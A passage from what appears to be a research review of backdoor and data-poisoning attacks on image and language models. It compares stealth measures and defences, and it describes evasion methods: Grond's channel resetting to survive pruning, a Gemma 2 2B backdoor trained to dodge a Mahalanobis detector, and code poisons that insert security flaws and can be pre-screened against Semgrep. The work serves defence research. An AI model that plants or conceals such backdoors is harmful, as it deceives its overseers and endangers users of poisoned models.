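| Adap-Patch | 92.2% | 0.050 | 1.91 | 9.91 | 3.94 | 10.2 |
| Narcissus | 98.9% | −0.007 | 1.90 | 6.88 | 2.15 | 2.13 |

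Qi and colleagues designed Adap-Patch to keep poisoned and clean samples from separating in the victim's features, and its silhouette score is far lower than that of BadNets. But its UCLC is higher, at 9.91 compared with 7.99 for BadNets and 6.09 for a clean model. On these numbers alone, Adap-Patch seems to leave less trace in the features than BadNets does, but more in the weights.

That conclusion is too strong. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four other attacks with different random seeds, UCLC typically varied by about 17%. With that much variation, two models trained the same way would often differ by about 2, which is roughly the gap here (1.9). Adap-Patch also scored well below BadNets on TAC and TUP.

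TUP is the most reliable of the three because it ranked those four attacks in the same order for every seed and target class. By TUP, Adap-Patch's footprint is less than half the size of BadNets' but more than twice that of Blend's. Adap-Patch is moderately visible in the weights and much less visible in the silhouette.

Two feature-space measures give conflicting results for Narcissus. Its silhouette is almost exactly 0, so its poisons seem fully mixed with clean images, but its sliced-Wasserstein distance is 1.90, three quarters of BadNets'. These results could both be right, because the silhouette uses the poisoned training images, while the Wasserstein distance uses test images with the trigger, which Narcissus makes three times as strong at test time. The silhouette is more relevant for someone inspecting a training set.

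### Small footprints from failed attacks

BppAttack on Imagenette shows how small the footprint of a failed attack can be:

| Poisoning rate | ASR | Sliced Wasserstein | TAC | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.6% | 1.34 | 59.2 | 0.607 |
| 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.227 |

At the lower rate, TAC is 150 times smaller because the trigger does almost nothing, which leaves little to detect. A paper that left out the ASR could present this as remarkable stealth.

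The effect can appear without any change to the attack. Across five seeds on CIFAR-10, WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. Its TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with weaker backdoors, and between 8.9 and 9.6 in the others.

When an attack fails, some measures fall much less than others. On Tiny-ImageNet, BppAttack's ASR dropped from 98.4% to 4.7% at the lower poisoning rate and its Wasserstein distance fell almost to zero, but its silhouette fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. The silhouette is computed on images that the model trained on. The model may have learned those images' wrong labels one by one, which would separate them from clean images without making the trigger work on new images.

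With a frozen encoder, the poisons' scores don't depend on whether the backdoor works, but a failed attack can still be mistaken for a stealthy one. A trigger too faint for any model to learn would barely move the embeddings, so the poisons would look clean but be harmless. A claim of stealth therefore still needs an attack success rate (ASR) from a model trained on the poisons.

To check their conclusions, Tajalli and colleagues removed the models with an ASR below 60%, and then those below 80%. The same three attacks still had the smallest footprints, but the evidence is limited because only one of eight Adap-Patch models and one of eight Grond models had an ASR of at least 80%.

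They therefore trained each of those two models 14 more times. In all 15 runs, Adap-Patch's silhouette was between 0.02 and 0.20, while the lowest among 28 models with other attacks was 0.37. The comparison favours Adap-Patch somewhat, because 0.3% of its models' training data was poisoned, compared with 5% for the others. In the main results, reducing the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3% lowered BadNets' silhouette from 0.507 to 0.355 and Blend's from 0.473 to 0.276.

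Attacks can succeed with very small input footprints. BppAttack and DFBA have the smallest, and both can reach an attack success rate (ASR) close to 100%. In the other two spaces, the models with the smallest footprints had lower ASRs. For example, the smallest feature footprint belonged to an Adap-Patch model with an ASR of 41.6%.

### Whether a footprint predicts what a defence will catch

A footprint matters in practice if some defence can use it. Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Three are designed to reconstruct the trigger, four to detect poisoned or triggered examples, and three to repair the model. For each measure and each defence, they calculated the correlation between a smaller footprint and better evasion, adjusting for the dataset and the original ASR.

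The strongest associations were between defences and measures that use the same kind of evidence. Input measures were most associated with defences that reconstruct triggers, feature measures with detectors of individual examples, and parameter measures with defences that repair the model. No measure predicted the outcome of every defence. Sixteen measures and ten defences make 160 possible pairs, and about eight would pass a 5% significance test by chance, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single pair.

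They draw practical advice from these results for anyone who claims that an attack is stealthy:

- Report the attacker's powers, the poisoning rate, the accuracy on clean data and the ASR alongside every footprint.
- State which space the claim is about, and use at least one measure from each space to support a broad claim.
- In input space, measure both pixel changes and visible differences, and specify whether the images have the training trigger or the test trigger.
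- In feature space, add a class-conditional measure if the poisons may split into groups by their original class.
- In parameter space, measure both the response to the trigger and the influence on later layers.

They also advise against combining the results into one score, because an attacker could optimise for any fixed score and because the measures differ for good reasons.

### Repairing the weights

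Xu and colleagues tested whether hiding a backdoor in the input or the features protects it from defences that change the weights. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 12 existing attacks, usually with 5% of the data poisoned, and applied nine such defences, four that prune suspicious channels and five that fine-tune the model.

CLP, one of the pruning methods, calculates UCLC for every channel and removes the channels with unusually high values. It needs no data. FT-SAM reduces unusually large weights by fine-tuning the model on a small clean set (here 500 images, 1% of the training data). The table gives the ASR for seven of the 12 attacks and for the team's own attack, Grond.

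| Attack | What it tries to hide | No defence | Average after pruning | Average after fine-tuning | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Nothing | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% | 2.8% |
| Blend | Nothing | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | The trigger | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| BppAttack | The trigger | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| SSDT | The features | 90.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
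| Adap-Blend | The features | 99.7% | 66.1% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| Narcissus | The wrong label | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% | 24.0% |
| Grond | All three spaces | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 80.1% |

FT-SAM reduced the ASR of all 12 existing attacks to 24% or less and lowered accuracy on clean images by no more than three percentage points. The two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, WaNet and BppAttack, were easier to remove than BadNets and Blend, which have visible triggers. This fits the team's suspicion that a fainter trigger needs stronger internal features.

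Other defences were less dependable. CLP left Adap-Blend's ASR at 99.6%. RNP, another pruning method, reduced it to 1.6% but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.7% to 78.6%. A defender using a single method without knowing the attack could easily have picked one that did nothing.

To find out why repair works, Xu and colleagues used the real trigger to calculate TAC for every channel, then disabled the channels with the highest values. For each of the ten existing attacks they tested, some cutoff removed the backdoor while keeping good accuracy on clean images. A defender without the trigger couldn't do this, but the result shows that those backdoors depend on relatively few channels.

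Repair also doesn't stop every attack. On ImageNet200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, FT-SAM cut the ASR of five of eight existing attacks to about 2% or less, but left SSDT at 76.0%, Narcissus at 83.4% and AdvDoor, whose trigger comes from an adversarial perturbation, at 98.9%. These tests used a different network as well as different images, so either could explain the change in results.

None of these defences identifies the poisoned examples, so although they can make one model safe, the poisons remain in the dataset for anyone who trains on it later.

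### An attack built to survive repair

Xu and colleagues designed Grond to show that an attacker can respond to defences. Its trigger is a faint pattern, calculated with a separately trained model to make images look like the target class to a network. The attacker adds the pattern only to images that already have the target label, and controls both the data and the training.

After every pass through the data, the attacker calculates $\sigma$, the UCLC of each channel, and resets the channels that stand out. If $\theta_k$ is the weights of channel $k$ in a layer, the rule is

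$$\theta_k \leftarrow \text{mean}(\theta) \quad \text{if} \quad \sigma(\theta_k) > \text{mean}(\sigma) + u \cdot \text{sd}(\sigma),$$

where $u$ is a fixed threshold. The attacker thus applies something close to CLP throughout training, and the backdoor has to spread over many channels to survive. In a test with the network InceptionNeXt, the ASR after FT-SAM was 2.4% without this step and 92.0% with it.

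Five methods that inspect a whole model for backdoors also did badly against Grond. None flagged more than five of 20 backdoored models at any of three poisoning rates.

Grond may still leave a sign in the weights, because models trained with it have an unusually low UCLC. In Tajalli and colleagues' 15 training runs on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 3.44 to 4.60, compared with 6.09 for their clean model and at least 6.04 for the 28 models with other attacks. CLP flags only high values, so it would miss this. A defender who knew which values ordinary training produces could notice it, although a harmless change in the training method might also lower UCLC.

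Xu and one other researcher worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. Tajalli and colleagues also give a more mixed assessment of Grond, whose trigger changes images more than the triggers of several older attacks do.

### Finding poisons by training on wrong labels

Another defence that Xu and colleagues tested does pick out individual poisons, but without looking for separation in the embeddings. CT, short for "confusion training", works in three steps:

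1. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, mixed with batches of clean images that have random labels.
2. The random labels stop the network from learning which real content goes with which label. They do not disturb the link between the trigger and the target label, because the clean images do not contain the trigger.
3. The defender flags every suspect example whose label the network still predicts correctly.

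The table gives the percentage of poisons found and, after the slash, the percentage of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Adap-Patch | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 / 3.3 | 72 / 0.2 | 99.96 / 1.4 |
| 1% | 100 / 0.1 | 99 / 1.2 | 42 / 13.5 |
| 0.3% | 100 / 0.4 | 57 / 7.7 | 19 / 12.7 |

The Adap-Patch results are the most direct evidence that poisons can look clean by one test and suspicious by another. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, SPECTRE removed none of the 150 Adap-Patch poisons from CIFAR-10. With the same number of poisons, CT found 86, but it also flagged 3,825 clean images, about 44 for every poison it found.

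CT finds nearly all of Grond's poisons at the highest poisoning rate but does little better than random flagging at 0.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to the trigger, which consists of features of the target class. CT's random labels disrupt the network's use of those features along with all the others.

### A detector that does not use the features

An attacker who controls training can aim directly at a feature score, as Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, did to test their own detector. The detector checks whether a model handles an input in the same way as inputs that the defender trusts:

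1. Start with the trained weights and make a long series of small, random changes to them, using trusted data to keep the model close to its original behaviour.
2. After each change, record the model's loss on the suspect input and on every trusted example. The loss measures how far the changed model has moved from its original answer.
3. Calculate the correlation between the suspect's losses and those of each trusted example, and average the results.

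For weights $w_1, \dots, w_T$ and a trusted set $D$, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z \in D} \text{corr}_t\big(\ell(x; w_t),\ \ell(z; w_t)\big),$$

and a low value marks an anomaly. If the model recognises two planes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector should raise the loss on both. A triggered image that the model calls a plane because of the trigger should be less affected.

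Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that this works because a backdoor has to leave clean accuracy intact, so it tends to use directions in weight space that clean predictions hardly depend on. They tested this in a network with about 12,500 weights. The 208 directions most important for trusted data contained 90% of the gradient for clean inputs, while 1,605 directions were needed to reach 90% for triggered inputs. Whether large models behave the same way is still unknown.

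Their main test for hidden features used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it to give a fixed hostile reply when the prompt contained a particular tag. In one version, the training also penalised the model when triggered prompts had a high Mahalanobis distance at any of eight layers. A separate model gave the same reply when a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

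| Detector | Tag | Software engineer's biography | Tag, trained to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ (rescales vectors first) | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED (ranks neighbours at several layers) | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Training against the Mahalanobis score worked against that score but was less effective against most others. Rescaling the vectors recovered much of the signal, and TED still had an AUROC of 0.910. Only the autoencoder did worse than chance. The features therefore still contained evidence of the backdoor, but whether a detector found it depended on the score it used.

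The biography model's Mahalanobis AUROC is even lower, although nobody trained it to evade detection. Its trigger is part of the meaning of ordinary text, and a software engineer's biography is not an outlier among other biographies.

The perfect score for functional attribution may not hold against an attacker who trains against that defence. Training in this test penalised the Mahalanobis distance, so the result shows only that hiding the backdoor from one detector did not hide it from a very different one.

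The detector also did well on images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a score that gives equal weight to reducing the ASR and preserving accuracy, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of dataset and attack, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. They used the true answers to choose the best threshold for each test, which helps detectors that give a continuous score, including theirs, more than defences that return a repaired model.

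When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Failed attacks may account for part of that drop, because a defence can't lower an already low ASR by much. If the ASR starts at 30%, even a perfect defence scores only 0.65.

Like other methods that use a reference set, this one works less well if the trusted examples contain the same trigger. With 5% contamination on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the simple average fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference.

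The method screens inputs to a trained model and would be slow for cleaning a training set. It took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma on one high-end processor, so scoring 100,000 texts would take about two weeks. The other detectors needed about a tenth of a second per input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast feature score first and using the slower method only on the inputs that score flags. For the model trained to hide, this would work only if the first filter had a loose threshold, because many of that model's triggered prompts get ordinary Mahalanobis scores.

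### Poisoned code without a trigger

Some text poisons get past several kinds of filter at once. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied models that generate Python code from written descriptions. The attacker leaves the description unchanged and replaces the safe code with code that does the same job but has a security flaw. The attacker uses no trigger and aims to make the model write similar flawed code for similar requests.

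Improta fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5 on 1,200 examples, up to 20% of them poisoned. The detectors were the spectral method, activation clustering and Semgrep, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw. The table gives the F1 for finding poisons. For comparison, the last row gives the F1 from flagging every example.

| Method | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral method, CodeBERT | 0.07 | 0.02 |
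| Spectral method, CodeT5+ | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Spectral method, AST-T5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Semgrep | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Flagging everything | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Activation clustering's best F1 was 0.40, for AST-T5 at the 20% poisoning rate, which is not much better than flagging every example. One version also flagged 61% of the examples in a dataset with no poisons, because it always divides the data into two groups.

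The spectral method had little chance of working here because it used the output of the model's encoder, which processes the description and not the code. The flaw is in the code, so a description has the same embedding whether it is paired with safe or flawed code. Any signal has to come from which descriptions the attacker chose. The FLIP attack has the same advantage with images.

On CodeBERT, the spectral method was less likely to flag poisons than clean examples. With 20% of the data poisoned, the published figures imply that it flagged about 2% of the poisons and 12% of the clean examples.

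Semgrep did better because it checks the part the attacker changed. At the 5% poisoning rate, it found 35 of 60 poisons and wrongly flagged 80 clean examples. At 20%, it found 149 of 240 with 38 false alarms. Recall was almost the same at both rates, so most of the rise in F1 came from more poisons and fewer false alarms. Semgrep only detects flaws that match its rules, so an attacker could run it first and keep only the poisons it misses.

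These results may exaggerate how hard a working attack is to detect. Improta reports how closely the models' code matched correct solutions, but not how often the poisoned models wrote flawed code. If they rarely did, the lack of separation in their features could be another case of a failed attack leaving little trace. This concern does not apply to the Semgrep results, which do not depend on a trained model.

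Other text poisons should be easier to find because the attacker wants the same output every time. The backdoored Gemma model learned one hostile sentence, so every poisoned training example contained it. A defender who counted repeated phrases in the responses, as *TraceGuard* does for captions, would find that sentence without knowing the trigger, even if the prompts looked ordinary. The code attack may leave no repeated phrase to count, because each poison contains code written for its own task.
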